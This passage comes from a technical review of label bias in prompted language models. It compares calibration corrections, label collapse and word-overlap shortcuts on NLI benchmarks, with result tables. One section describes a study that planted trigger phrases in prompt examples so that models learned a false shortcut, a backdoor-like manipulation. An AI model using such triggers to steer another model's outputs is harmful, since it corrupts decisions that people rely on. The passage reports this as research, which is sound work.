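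On RTE, Zhou and colleagues tested whether the method made accuracy depend less on the prompt. Accuracy barely changed when they reordered the examples, and the method beat plain prompting with all ten templates they tried. It also recovered most of the accuracy lost when they used pairs of emoji as labels.

The method did not always help. With PaLM 2-L, it lowered accuracy on two paraphrase tests, from 73.2% to 70.4% and from 82.6% to 79.6%. Uneven label proportions would explain this, because the average then contains some of the right answer along with the bias. With PaLM 2-S, tuning the subtraction's strength γ on labelled questions raised accuracy from 68.6% to 74.3% on the first of those paraphrase tests and from 75.0% to 83.9% on CB, so subtracting the full average was the wrong amount there. On other tests, tuning had less to correct and sometimes did slight harm. Accuracy fell from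 84.1% to 82.7% on RTE and by one or two points on all three parts of ANLI, probably because a strength tuned on a sample partly fits chance features of that sample.

### Labels of more than one token

All these methods treat a label as a single token, like "True". Many labels are longer, such as "not entailment" or the topic names in a large classification test. A model's probability for a longer label is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so long labels start at a disadvantage. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) shows that dividing by a prior makes this worse. The long label's probability is tiny for the real input and even smaller for "N/A", so their ratio can be enormous.

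One experiment added an irrelevant label, the opening sentence of *A Tale of Two Cities*, to a sentiment task. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters was given a glowing product review whose correct label was "very positive". Plain scoring chose "positive" and gave the Dickens label a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴, while contextual calibration gave the Dickens label 99%.

Normalized contextual calibration replaces the probability of an n-token label with its nth root, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. It does the same for the placeholder runs, then divides the first result by the second. In the example, "very positive" got 81% and Dickens got 4%. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense use five placeholders, including "Lorem ipsum".

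They ran the same model with five examples on eight datasets, some with as many as 150 labels. Macro-F1 averaged 54.2 for plain scoring, 15.4 for contextual calibration, 17.7 for domain-context calibration and 22.2 for Batch Calibration. With the root applied first, the three corrections scored 63.5, 65.6 and 65.9. The drop to 15.4 reflects the label lengths in these datasets, so it is weak evidence about how the same methods perform on NLI. On the four-topic news test, whose labels are mostly short, contextual calibration scored 84.0 and Batch Calibration 86.9, against 83.8 for plain scoring, while the normalized version fell to 78.0. The root changes nothing for "True" and "False", because each is one token and n is therefore 1. For NLI, it is better to use labels of equal length if the prompt allows it.

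### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The PaLM 2 scores are dated, and later comparisons on newer models only partly agree with them. In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) tested corrections on open-weight models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Falcon 3 families. Their own method is Batch Calibration, except that they average over 100 questions chosen so that every true label appears equally often. This requires labels, but it removes the error from uneven label proportions, because the average of a balanced set falls midway between the classes. They tried calibration sets of 20 to 1,000 questions, and accuracy improved little beyond 100.

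For NLI they used 6,000 pairs each from the Stanford corpus (SNLI) and MNLI, evenly split between three labels, with two examples in the prompt and the digits 0, 1 and 2 as the answers. These are the accuracies for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, in its base form and the form trained to follow instructions:

| Method | SNLI, base | SNLI, instruct | MNLI, base | MNLI, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
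| Plain prompting | 49.0% | 53.4% | 49.2% | 59.7% |
| Contextual calibration | 60.7% | 54.6% | 57.9% | 64.1% |
| Batch Calibration | 53.3% | 55.6% | 58.0% | 63.3% |
| Balanced mean (RBCorr) | 54.4% | 57.1% | 59.1% | 64.4% |

Every correction helped in every column. The balanced mean was narrowly the best in three of the four, and contextual calibration was the best in the other by six points. This is unexpected given the account of "N/A" entailing "N/A". Bhatt and Ivanova also measured how far the mix of answers was from an even split, and contextual calibration left that distance almost unchanged for the base model on both corpora. It seems to have replaced one skew with another that happened to do less harm. On four-way exam questions, contextual calibration lowered the base model's accuracy by 10 to 14 points, whereas the other two corrections changed it by less than one point. I would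 not rely on contextual calibration, because it can do either of these things without warning.

Guo and Yuan found 45 cases where a model gave nearly every input the same label. A single offset from Batch Calibration restored accuracy in 36 of them, while contextual calibration did so in 16 and a version of PMI that depends on the question did so in four. Their inputs were single sentences, so the trouble with sentence pairs cannot explain why contextual calibration's "N/A" input did so much worse than Batch Calibration's average. Their test sets were also exactly balanced, which suits Batch Calibration best.

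These estimates often fail to transfer to new settings. Bhatt and Ivanova applied the correction computed for one setting to another, changing only the dataset, only the model or only the prompt. They counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the reduction in bias. By that measure, 22% of transfers across datasets succeeded and 10% of those across models or prompts, so anyone who edits the prompt or upgrades the model has to measure the bias again.

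### What each method needs

| Method | In place of the question | Extra runs per prompt | Needs besides label probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-conditional PMI | a short task string | 1 | nothing |
| Contextual calibration | three placeholders | 3 | nothing |
| Domain-context calibration | 20 jumbles of words | 20 | about 50 unlabelled texts |
| Batch Calibration | nothing, as it uses the real questions | 0 | ten or more unlabelled questions |
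| Balanced mean | nothing, as it uses the real questions | up to 100 | about 100 labelled questions |
| Normalized contextual calibration | five placeholders | 5 for each label | the probability of every token in every label |

These run counts assume a fixed prompt. If a system looks up new examples for each question, using three placeholders takes four runs per question instead of one, and using 20 jumbles takes 21. Tan and colleagues designed Surprise Calibration to avoid these extra runs. All the methods also need a fixed list of possible answers, as *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) points out, so none of them applies to open-ended writing. Task Calibration, which was built for pairs of sentences, also needs a premise and a hypothesis that it can separate.

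Label probabilities are easy to get from an open-weight model but often hard to get from a commercial one. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense wrote in November 2025 that many proprietary models do not return full token probabilities, and that services which return some, such as OpenAI's, typically return only the 20 most likely tokens. For two-way NLI, 20 tokens are usually enough, because a couple of solved examples put nearly all the probability on "True" and "False". If one of these labels is missing from the list, its probability is at most that of the lowest token shown, which only bounds the log-odds. In a task with 150 labels, most labels will be missing from the list.

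A user who sees only the model's answers can still estimate the probabilities by asking repeatedly, provided the service samples words in proportion to their probabilities. Estimating the prior takes only one answer to each of several hundred questions, because the share of "True" answers approximates the average probability needed for a shift. Estimating the score of a single question takes many repetitions. If the model answers "True" 60% of the time, 100 repetitions give the log-odds with a standard error of about 0.2.

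Sampling takes fewer queries if the user repeats only the doubtful questions. If all 100 answers to a question are "True", the probability of "False" is probably under 3%, so the log-odds of "True" are probably above about 3.5, and a threshold below that would not change the answer. But a strongly biased model answers nearly every question this way, and its threshold may need to be above 3.5. Sampling fails for such a model, where the correction would matter most, and the remaining option is to change the examples or the wording of the prompt.

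With an open-weight model, one can also change the model itself. He, Long and Roy (2024), in *Prompt-Based Bias Calibration for Better Zero/Few-Shot Learning of Language Models*, had GPT-4 write meaningless inputs such as "A message without purpose." They then trained RoBERTa to give every label the same probability on these inputs, adjusting only its bias parameters (the constants added within its layers), which are about 0.1% of all its parameters. One batch of 32 inputs was enough. With more batches, accuracy began to fall and became unstable.

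Training the network's constants on meaningless inputs raised accuracy on news topics, with no examples in the prompt, from 47.0% to 54.5%, while correcting the output scores raised it to 54.3%. On tweet sentiment, training raised accuracy from 19.7% to 51.7%, and correcting the scores raised it to 43.4%. Training can do more than shift the scores by a fixed amount, because the changed constants can affect different inputs differently. It has the same weakness as placeholders, since it assumes that a meaningless input should leave the model undecided.

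## How much bias a shift removes when it is the same for every input

Subtracting one number from every score can correct only a preference for one label that stays constant across inputs. Guo and Yuan looked for the most extreme form of this preference, which they call label collapse, where a model gives the same label to every question.

### Why accuracy near 50% hides a collapse

As on HANS, a model that gives the same answer throughout a balanced test scores 50%. More generally, if half of a set of reviews are positive, a model that answers "positive" to a share p of them cannot score above

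½ + min(p, 1 − p)

If it answers "positive" 10% of the time, its accuracy is at most 60%, even when every one of those answers is right.

Accuracy also can't show whether a collapsed model has any useful information. Here are the log-odds of "positive" that two invented models give to four reviews:

| | Positive reviews | Negative reviews | Mean | Accuracy, threshold at 0 | Accuracy, threshold at the mean |
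|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5.0, 4.6 | 3.4, 3.0 | 4.0 | 50% | 100% |
| Model B | 4.3, 3.7 | 4.4, 3.6 | 4.0 | 50% | 50% |

Both models answer "positive" four times out of four. Moving the threshold to the mean makes Model A perfect and leaves Model B guessing.

For this reason, Guo and Yuan examined how the log-odds spread over a set of questions. If nearly all the scores are far to one side of zero, the model has collapsed. If they are also tightly clustered, the model is barely responding to the questions. A wide spread is only a hint that the scores carry useful information, because they can also vary with something irrelevant, such as the length of a review.

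Log-odds more than 3 away from zero are a warning sign that a condition will collapse when the model writes out its answers. Across 1,502 conditions, 92.5% of those with this sign did collapse, and 84.7% of those that collapsed had the sign. Checking for it takes only one run of the model per question.

### Which label words cause a collapse

Guo and Yuan tested five models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. Llama-3 and Qwen3.5 generate text from left to right, one token at a time. LLaDA, its chat-tuned version LLaDA-Instruct, and iLLaDA are diffusion models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several rounds. The models classified film-review sentences by sentiment and statements by safety.

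The experiments used 20 pairs of label words. Some pairs, such as "positive" and "negative", name the classes. With others, such as "circle" and "square", the model has to work out from the examples which word stands for which class. The prompts held up to 30 examples in one of four orders: alternating between the labels, grouped by label, in runs of three, or shuffled. Each combination of model, word pair, order and number of examples had 200 questions. When the number of examples was even, both labels appeared equally often in the prompt, so the majority label bias that Zhao and colleagues described cannot explain a collapse in those cases.

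The table shows the share of questions each model answered with the first word of the pair, after eight alternating examples. The correct share is 50%.

| Label words | LLaDA | iLLaDA | LLaDA-Instruct | Llama-3 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| circle / square | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| strong / weak | 49% | 48% | 47% | 59% | 48% |
| positive / negative | 89% | 50% | 90% | 91% | 88% |
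| safe / unsafe | 35% | 0% | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| true / false | 41% | 0% | 96% | 88% | 58% |
| yes / no | 46% | 48% | 57% | 100% | 100% |

The choice of words mattered more than the type of model. "Strong" and "weak" was the only pair that worked for all five models, and "circle" and "square" failed for all of them. Neither pair in the last two rows, "True" and "False" or "Yes" and "No", worked for every model. This is a concern for NLI tests, which usually use these answers, although the questions here were not NLI questions.

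Reordering the examples did not help when the bias was strong. When the bias was weaker, the order could determine which label the model repeated. With "ancient" and "modern" as the labels, three models answered "ancient" at least 93% of the time when the examples alternated, and all five answered "modern" at least 83% of the time when the examples were grouped by label.

### What more examples do to a collapsed model

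With "safe" and "unsafe" as the labels and alternating examples, iLLaDA never answered "safe" with any number of examples from 4 to 30, and Qwen3.5 did so at most 3% of the time. Llama-3 also leaned strongly toward "unsafe" at first, but this lean slowly weakened as examples were added. LLaDA leaned toward "unsafe" at first and then toward "safe" with 24 or more examples, but only when the number of examples was even.

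Odd and even numbers of examples give different results because the labels alternate. An even number of examples ends on the negative label, while an odd number ends on the positive label and includes one extra positive example. With "true" and "false", Llama-3's log-odds favored "true" by 3 to 4 after an even number of examples and were near zero after an odd number. So the model leaned away from the last label, as Qwen3-4B did in Gao and Gao's short prompts, but some of Guo and Yuan's models still swung back and forth at 30 examples. Guo and Yuan leave the cause open.

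A correction can also stop working as the prompt grows. Contextual calibration brought LLaDA's share of "positive" answers down to between 56% and 61% for prompts of up to 16 examples, but the share was back at 100% by 24 examples. Rostami (2026), in *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?*, reports that a small vision-language model's accuracy on a four-way task fell from 94% to 38% as the prompt grew to 64 correctly labelled examples.

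### Repairing 45 collapsed conditions

At eight examples, Guo and Yuan had log-odds for 86 combinations of model and word pair, of which 45 had collapsed. They subtracted a different reference value for each method:

| Value subtracted | Collapsed conditions repaired |
|---|---|
| Log-odds for placeholders (contextual calibration) | 16 of 45 |
| Log-odds for random words from the task's texts | 16 of 45 |
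| Log-odds for the same question without examples (a form of PMI) | 4 of 45 |
| Average log-odds over the test questions (Batch Calibration) | 45 to balance, 36 to accuracy |

Guo and Yuan take the 45 out of 45 result as a sign of a bias that does not depend on the question. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because subtracting the mean from almost any set of scores leaves roughly half of them above zero. It does so even for Model B in the invented example, whose scores are unrelated to the right answers. The exceptions are very lopsided distributions, such as nine scores of 1 and one score of 11, where the mean is 2 and only one score in ten lies above it. The real evidence that a constant was hiding useful information is the 36 conditions that regained accuracy, 25 of which reached at least 89%.

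Contextual calibration failed mostly because it subtracted too little, although the placeholders always gave the correct direction of the bias. Guo and Yuan divided the bias measured with the placeholders by the average log-odds on real questions. If the average is 8 and the placeholders give 4, the ratio is 0.5, and a typical question is still 4 above the threshold after the correction. Among the 38 most severe collapses, contextual calibration repaired none of the 18 with a ratio below 0.55 and four of the five with a ratio of at least 0.8. The total of 16 repairs may be generous, because a collapse counted as repaired if the share of "positive" answers merely returned to between 20% and 80%.

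The method that subtracts the same question's score without examples did worst, as one would expect from s(x) = r(x) + b + h(x). That score contains some of r(x), the part that tracks the right answer, so subtracting it removes information along with the bias. The subtraction also leaves in any bias the examples add.

In the nine conditions that regained balance but not accuracy, the scores resembled Model B's, and none of the corrections that Guo and Yuan tried worked in eight of them. Contextual calibration helped in the ninth, Llama-3 with "ancient" and "modern", which suggests that its scores may have held some information and the mean was the wrong threshold. The AUC for each condition would show whether its scores held information.

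They then checked the pattern on three new word pairs whose labels have equal numbers of tokens: new/old, valid/invalid and moral/immoral. Of 405 conditions, 298 had collapsed. Subtracting the mean balanced all 298 but brought only 207 (69%) to an accuracy of 70% or more. So the constant bias was not the only problem in the other 91.

On a news-sorting task with four labels, Batch Calibration repaired 824 of 894 collapses, while contextual calibration repaired only 49. The advantage of the test average over placeholders is much larger here than with two labels. Guo and Yuan counted a model as collapsed on this task if it gave one label to at least 70% of the questions, so the repairs presumably made answers more varied, but not necessarily better.

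Correcting the scores is also easier than correcting the text a diffusion model generates. When Guo and Yuan applied the placeholder correction during the rounds in which the three diffusion models fill in blanks, it cleanly repaired four of 96 conditions. It barely changed the models' answers on circle/square and true/false, and it sometimes overcorrected a model that was not biased.

### A failed repair in log diagnosis

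Guo and Yuan's questions were single sentences with clean labels. In *TriCalRAG*, Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026) tried the same two corrections on a practical task, in which a model reads five lines from a computer system's log and decides whether something has gone wrong. They took 150 incidents, half of them anomalies, from each of four public log collections, and tested Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters and Mistral-Small with 22 billion. The prompts had no examples, two fixed examples, or the three most similar past incidents with their correct labels.

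Without examples, Mistral-Small labeled 99.3% of the incidents in one collection as anomalies. Its accuracy there was about 50%. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies caught, still looked respectable because always answering "anomaly" on a balanced set gives an F1 of 0.67.

To find out whether label bias explained such results, Patel and colleagues read the log-probabilities directly and applied each correction. They called a configuration degenerate if the model flagged more than 85% or fewer than 15% of the incidents. Each cell below covers eight configurations, two models on four collections:

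| Prompt | No correction | Contextual calibration | Batch Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Two fixed examples | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Three similar incidents | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total degenerate, of 24 | 11 | 10 | 12 |

Neither correction helped overall, and contextual calibration made two previously sound configurations degenerate. Patel and colleagues conclude that similar incidents give the model evidence specific to each case, which correcting a fixed label preference cannot do.

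The Batch Calibration column is hard to reconcile with Guo and Yuan's result, though. If the method centres the scores on their own mean, more than 85% of them can stay on one side of it only if a few are extreme. Perhaps the log data produced such scores, or the method averaged over a different set of incidents. Until someone plots the scores, the experiment is weak evidence against label bias as the cause. The similar incidents may also have helped for a simpler reason. Patel and colleagues removed the incident itself from the search but could not rule out near-duplicates, and a model can copy a near-duplicate's label without diagnosing the incident, much as MT-NLG could with examples from the same HANS subcase.

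### Unequal accuracy across classes

A model can also favour some labels without collapsing. Lin and You (2024), in *Balancing Class Accuracies for Language Models in Inference Time*, measured how uneven a model's accuracy is with COBias, the average absolute difference in accuracy between every two classes. When Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters sorted news stories into four classes with one example in the prompt, it got 97% of business stories right but 19% of technology stories, most of which it labelled as business.

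The DNIP correction multiplies each class's probability by a weight between 0 and 1. This is again a shift, but DNIP sets its size from labelled data. It searches for weights that lower the error rate, even out accuracy across classes, and increase agreement between predictions and true classes. On the news task, accuracy rose to 84% for technology and fell to 85% for business.

Averaged over three models and seven datasets, the shift reduced unevenness by 27 percentage points and raised accuracy by 12. Adding examples to the prompt did much less. With the 13-billion-parameter model, going from one random example to five lowered average unevenness only from 40.5 to 39.2 points, though a prompt with one example of each class lowered it to 25.6. Ten labelled examples were enough for the shift to bring some improvement, and the gain in accuracy levelled off at around 500.

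The results on RTE, the two-way NLI task, show why the unevenness needs to be read together with the accuracy:

| Model | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, DNIP | Gap between classes, plain | Gap between classes, DNIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 55.4% | 50.8% | 82.4 points | 7.1 points |
| Llama 2, 7B | 66.3% | 73.9% | 61.6 points | 1.9 points |
| Llama 2, 13B | 71.5% | 74.3% | 43.4 points | 4.3 points |

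After the correction, all three models showed almost no preference between the two labels. The Llama models gave more correct answers as a result. GPT-2-XL, which had mostly answered "True" before, now guessed evenly between the labels, and its accuracy was no better than chance. Han and colleagues' clustering method did not help GPT-2-XL on this task either.

Similar accuracy across classes is also a separate goal from high overall accuracy. *Let the Fuzzy Rule Speak* (Lin and You, 2024) compared DNIP with Batch Calibration on the 13-billion-parameter model. On RTE, Batch Calibration was more accurate (76.1% against 74.3%) but left a wider accuracy gap between the classes (16.4 points against 4.3). Over all seven datasets, DNIP was more accurate (69.2% against 62.6%) and had a smaller gap.

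Much of DNIP's advantage comes from DDI, a task of sorting drug pairs by how the drugs interact. Batch Calibration, which pushes a model toward using every label equally, raised accuracy there only from 7.2% to 14.4%, while DNIP reached 40.4%. But about 83% of the test pairs have no interaction, so always answering "no interaction" would score about 83%. In *Ensemble Debiasing Across Class and Sample Levels for Fairer Prompting Accuracy*, Lin, Wang and You (2025) ran a search that minimised only errors, and it reached almost exactly that score. Its unevenness was 40 points, which is what a model would get by giving the same one of five answers every time. Always answering "no interaction" is the most accurate approach here, but it would miss every dangerous interaction.

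The two later papers replace some of the weights with curves. A curve can raise a class's probability when it is in the middle of its range and set it to zero when it is high, which no single weight can do, so the correction can reorder the inputs. In the 2025 paper, most classes kept a simple weight, and the search chose curves more often for the classes where the model had been weakest. The combined method raised average accuracy with one example from DNIP's 69.2% to 72.2%, but DDI alone accounts for about 60% of that gain. On RTE, which has only two labels, the weights, the curves and the combination all scored between 74.3% and 74.5%, so the more flexible corrections gained almost nothing over a well-sized shift.

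### What balanced answers prove

If half the pairs in a test are entailments and a model answers "True" half the time, it has wrongly answered "True" exactly as often as it has wrongly answered "False". Its accuracy could still be high or low. On a test of 1,000 pairs, five errors of each kind would give 99% accuracy, while 250 of each would give 50%.

On a two-label test with equal numbers of examples in each class, the gap in accuracy between the classes is twice the difference between the share of "True" answers and 50%. A model that answers "True" 60% of the time has a gap of 20 points. Closing the gap is therefore the same result as balancing the answers. On a test where entailments are rare, balanced answers would be a sign of error.

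Balanced predictions are also weaker evidence of reduced bias when the correction itself balances them, as subtracting the test average does. A rise in accuracy after the shift is better evidence, because centring random scores on their mean leaves accuracy at 50%. Even when accuracy rises, the remaining errors can cancel out across different kinds of input, as MT-NLG's did on HANS.

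## Shortcuts that depend on the input

MT-NLG's errors on HANS favored one label for some kinds of sentences and the other label for others, so part of its bias must come from h(x), the term in s(x) = r(x) + b + h(x) for bias that varies from pair to pair. Subtracting a constant from s(x) removes h(x) only if h(x) is the same for every pair in the test. This is very nearly true on HANS for a model that relies on word overlap, because the overlap there is always complete.

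### How a shift fitted on HANS can mislead

Let h₀ be the amount that the shortcut adds to every HANS score. Since half the pairs are entailments, the mean score is about b + h₀, and subtracting the mean removes both terms. On ordinary pairs, where the sentences share fewer words, the shortcut doesn't add h₀, so subtracting it introduces an error.

The invented model from earlier scores +2 on entailed pairs and −2 on the others, and one copy of it has a label bias that adds 3 to every score. Here, the copy with the shortcut adds 3 only when the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. On HANS, both copies score +5 on entailed pairs and +1 on the others. On ordinary pairs with partial overlap, the biased copy still scores +5 and +1, but the copy with the shortcut scores +2 and −2 and needs no correction.

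| Threshold | Tested on | Copy with label bias | Copy with shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | HANS | 50% | 50% |
| Zero | ordinary pairs | 50% | 100% |
| Mean score on HANS | HANS | 100% | 100% |
| Mean score on HANS | ordinary pairs | 100% | 50% |
| Mean score on ordinary pairs | HANS | 100% | 50% |

The last two rows are the control that would distinguish the two faults. A shift fitted on either kind of pair works on the other if the fault is a label bias, but fails on the other if it is an overlap shortcut. The difference between the two means also estimates the size of the shortcut, which is 0 for the copy with label bias and 3 for the copy with the shortcut. Both sets need equal numbers of entailments and non-entailments, since otherwise the means contain part of the right answer. The ordinary pairs should also resemble HANS in length and vocabulary, because differences other than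 overlap could move the scores too.

No published study seems to have run this control on a prompted model. The Megatron-Turing team reported its shift only on HANS. Bhatt and Ivanova transferred shifts between datasets, but their NLI pairs came from SNLI and MNLI, neither of which isolates overlap.

Unlike in the example, word overlap partly predicts the right answer on ordinary pairs in real datasets. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a three-way NLI test about Southeast Asian cultures, includes a rule that uses only the number of words the two sentences share. It labels the pairs with the most overlap as entailment, those in the middle as contradiction and the rest as neutral. The rule reached an F1 score of 57% on the unfiltered pairs and 40% on a version filtered to be hard. A model that uses the shortcut therefore gains accuracy on many ordinary tests. Anyone running the control should report results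 for high-overlap and low-overlap pairs separately.

### Similar HANS scores from different faults

A cheaper check needs no shift at all, only the same model and prompt on both kinds of pairs. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* provides one, with 3,000 MNLI pairs balanced across the labels and 3,000 HANS pairs for each heuristic. The prompts held three examples from MNLI. Averaged over the three heuristics, the HANS results for four of its models were:

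| Model | MNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, non-entailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM3, 6B | 35.6% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 70B | 57.8% | 99.8% | 2.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.7% | 93.8% | 23.8% |
| GPT-4 | 83.9% | 94.0% | 87.5% |

On HANS, ChatGLM3 and Llama 2 both answered "entailment" nearly every time. On MNLI, a model that always gave the same answer would score 33%. ChatGLM3 scored 35.6%, so a strong label bias could explain both of its results. Llama 2 scored 57.8%, so it must have given some other label to at least 24% of the MNLI pairs, compared with about 1.5% of the HANS pairs. Its preference for "entailment" therefore depended on the sentences, and a shift large enough to balance its answers on HANS would probably make many of its MNLI answers wrong.

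### Shortcuts that the examples teach

The MNLI examples in those prompts did some of the damage themselves. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the same study varied where the examples came from:

| Examples | MNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, non-entailed | HANS, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 65.2% | 60.8% | 63.0% |
| From MNLI | 61.7% | 93.8% | 23.8% | 58.8% |
| From HANS | not tested | 83.4% | 60.5% | 72.0% |

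Few-shot examples from MNLI raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on MNLI by five points but pushed its answers on HANS heavily toward "entailment". Without examples, the model had answered "neutral" too often on MNLI, so a push away from "neutral" helped there. The same push hurt on HANS, where word overlap already favoured "entailment". This is the closest published experiment to the control described above, but it uses examples instead of a shift.

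Few-shot examples from HANS raised accuracy over all of HANS by nine points. The researchers conclude that even these examples did worse than no examples, but that holds for non-entailed pairs of the subsequence and constituent types, where accuracy fell by two and five points. Some of the overall gain may come from copying, as with MT-NLG's matched examples. Each heuristic has ten templates, so three random examples have about a 27% chance of including the test pair's own template.

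*Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* tested more directly whether models pick up a shortcut from the prompt. The prompts contained example film or product reviews, and the researchers added a meaningless trigger, such as the sentence "This is a shortcut.", to the examples with one label. They added the same trigger to test reviews with the other label, so a model that had learned to link the trigger to the first label would get them wrong. With the word "movie" as the trigger, GPT-2 large's accuracy on one set of film reviews fell from 63% to 22%, far below chance. The same prompts changed accuracy on reviews without a trigger by less than 7 points, so the triggers had not simply made the models worse at the task.

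In a prompt with eight examples, putting the trigger in one lowered accuracy more than putting it in four. A distinctive style, such as biblical English, also worked as a trigger when the examples of one label were written in it. In this report's notation, the prompt adds a term to h(x) that is zero for most inputs and large for those with the trigger, so subtracting a mean from every score would barely change it. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* calls such cues "acquired shortcuts" and lists word overlap among them, but overlap also affects models given no examples. In that setting, Llama 2 Chat with 13 billion parameters got 98% of entailed HANS pairs right and 16% of the others.

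The word "shortcut" has a third use, for a bias that a shift can fix. In *Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning*, Jang, Jang and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-J several sets of news articles as examples, with the same labels in the same order. Every article in one set had something to do with business. With that set, GPT-J gave "business" an average probability of 0.34 over a balanced test, compared with 0.27 for a set that leaned towards technology. This is a label bias, because the subject matter of the examples changed the model's preference for every test input.

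Their correction takes each example in turn, removes it from the prompt, and asks the model to label it using the others. It repeats this with the words of the removed example shuffled. The average of all these label probabilities estimates the prior, and the method divides by it:

prior(y) = (1/K) Σ [ λ · P(y | example i) + (1 − λ) · P(y | shuffled example i) ]

K is the number of examples, and λ, usually 0.5, weights the two parts. With eight examples, the method needs 16 extra model runs per prompt but no unlabelled data. Across 27 datasets, it raised GPT-J's macro-F1 from 0.48 to 0.60. It uses the same prior for every test input, so it has the same limits as any other constant shift.

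### A correction that changes with the input

*Task Calibration* (Li, Luo et al., 2024) computes a separate correction for each sentence pair, since a model may answer from only one of the two sentences. Earlier work had found that a system shown only the hypothesis can do surprisingly well on NLI, because the way people write hypotheses reveals some of the labels.

The method runs the model three times per question, once with both sentences, once with the premise alone and once with the hypothesis alone. It chooses the label y with the largest

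p(y | both) × log [ p(y | both)² / ( p(y | premise) · p(y | hypothesis) ) ]

Suppose the model gives "True" a probability of 0.6 from the premise and hypothesis together, 0.6 from the premise alone and 0.9 from the hypothesis alone. The probabilities for "False" are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. The score for "True" is 0.6 × log(0.36/0.54), or −0.24. The score for "False" is 0.4 × log(0.16/0.04), or 0.55. The answer changes from "True" to "False" because adding the premise to the hypothesis lowered the probability of "True" from 0.9 to 0.6.

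Without the factor in front of the logarithm, the rule for two labels is

s(both) > ½ [ s(premise) + s(hypothesis) ]

where each s is a label log-odds. This is a threshold that moves from pair to pair, so it can change the ranking of the pairs, which no fixed shift can do. The factor in front matters only when the premise alone and the hypothesis alone give clearly different probabilities.

The main evidence for the problem comes from SciTail, a set of science questions. Over 90% of the wrong answers from Mistral-7B, an open model, matched the answers it gave when shown only the hypothesis. But label bias alone could produce a match close to 90%. SciTail has two labels, and a model with a strong, constant preference for one would choose it for most hypotheses shown alone and in most of its errors.

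The accuracy figures are more useful, since Batch Calibration removes a constant preference and leaves single-sentence cues in place. These are results with no examples in the prompt:

| Model and method | RTE | QNLI | SciTail | MNLI | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, plain | 74.4% | 74.8% | 60.5% | 66.4% | 58.4% |
| Mistral-7B, Batch Calibration | 74.7% | 75.3% | 61.7% | 66.7% | 61.3% |
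| Mistral-7B, Task Calibration | 78.0% | 77.8% | 64.3% | 68.1% | 63.0% |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B, plain | 53.1% | 49.5% | 39.9% | 37.6% | 44.2% |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B, Batch Calibration | 60.6% | 59.1% | 50.9% | 46.5% | 52.2% |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B, Task Calibration | 57.0% | 64.8% | 63.4% | 45.3% | 58.5% |

The shift did almost nothing for Mistral-7B on the four NLI sets, while Task Calibration added one to four points. Llama 2 gained a great deal from the shift, so it had a large label bias. On that model, Task Calibration did better than the shift on some sets and worse on others.

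Task Calibration also turns many right answers into wrong ones. Li and colleagues report that it corrected 61% of the errors on QNLI. If that figure is for Phi-3, the small Microsoft model in their worked examples, which got 27.3% of the examples wrong, the method fixed its answers on nearly 17% of all examples. Accuracy rose by only 5.8 points, from 72.7% to 78.5%, so the method must have made right answers wrong on about 11% of the examples.

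Removing single-sentence cues does not remove the effect of word overlap, which exists only between two sentences. Running the model separately on "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors" can't measure that effect, so it stays in s(both) at full strength. The method has no published results on HANS. The closest dataset in the table is PAWS, where the model decides whether two sentences with nearly the same words mean the same thing. On PAWS, the method improved Mistral-7B by 1.7 points over Batch Calibration.

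### Accuracy by label, with and without written-out reasoning

Neither kind of correction is aimed at overlap, so researchers have tried getting the model to work through the grammar before it answers. Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, tested ten models on 600 HANS pairs, 100 for each combination of heuristic and label. The prompt had eight examples from MNLI, which gave only the answers in one version and a written analysis before each answer in another.

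GPT-4 scored 97% on entailments and 64% on non-entailments. Flan-PaLM, a Google model with extra training in following instructions, scored 100% and 39%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 did better on non-entailments, with 72% on entailments and 91% on non-entailments. Averaged over the two labels, GPT-4 scored 80.5% and text-davinci-002 scored 81.5%, so overall accuracy hides their opposite leanings.

With written-out reasoning, accuracy on entailments mostly rose and accuracy on non-entailments mostly fell. Mueller and colleagues take this as heavier reliance on the heuristics. A rough calculation suggests a different description for several of the models. Assume that the scores of entailed and non-entailed pairs follow two bell curves of equal width. The two accuracies then determine how many standard deviations separate the centres of the curves, wherever the threshold happens to be. This separation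 is in the last two columns:

| Model | Answer only, entailed / not | With reasoning, entailed / not | Separation, answer only | Separation, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97% / 64% | 97% / 58% | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| text-davinci-002 | 72% / 91% | 97% / 57% | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| code-davinci-002 | 92% / 81% | 97% / 59% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| PaLM | 98% / 60% | 99% / 55% | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Llama 2, 70B | 94% / 68% | 98% / 51% | 2.0 | 2.1 |
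| CodeLlama | 89% / 69% | 68% / 79% | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| text-davinci-001 | 56% / 82% | 99% / 2% | 1.1 | 0.3 |

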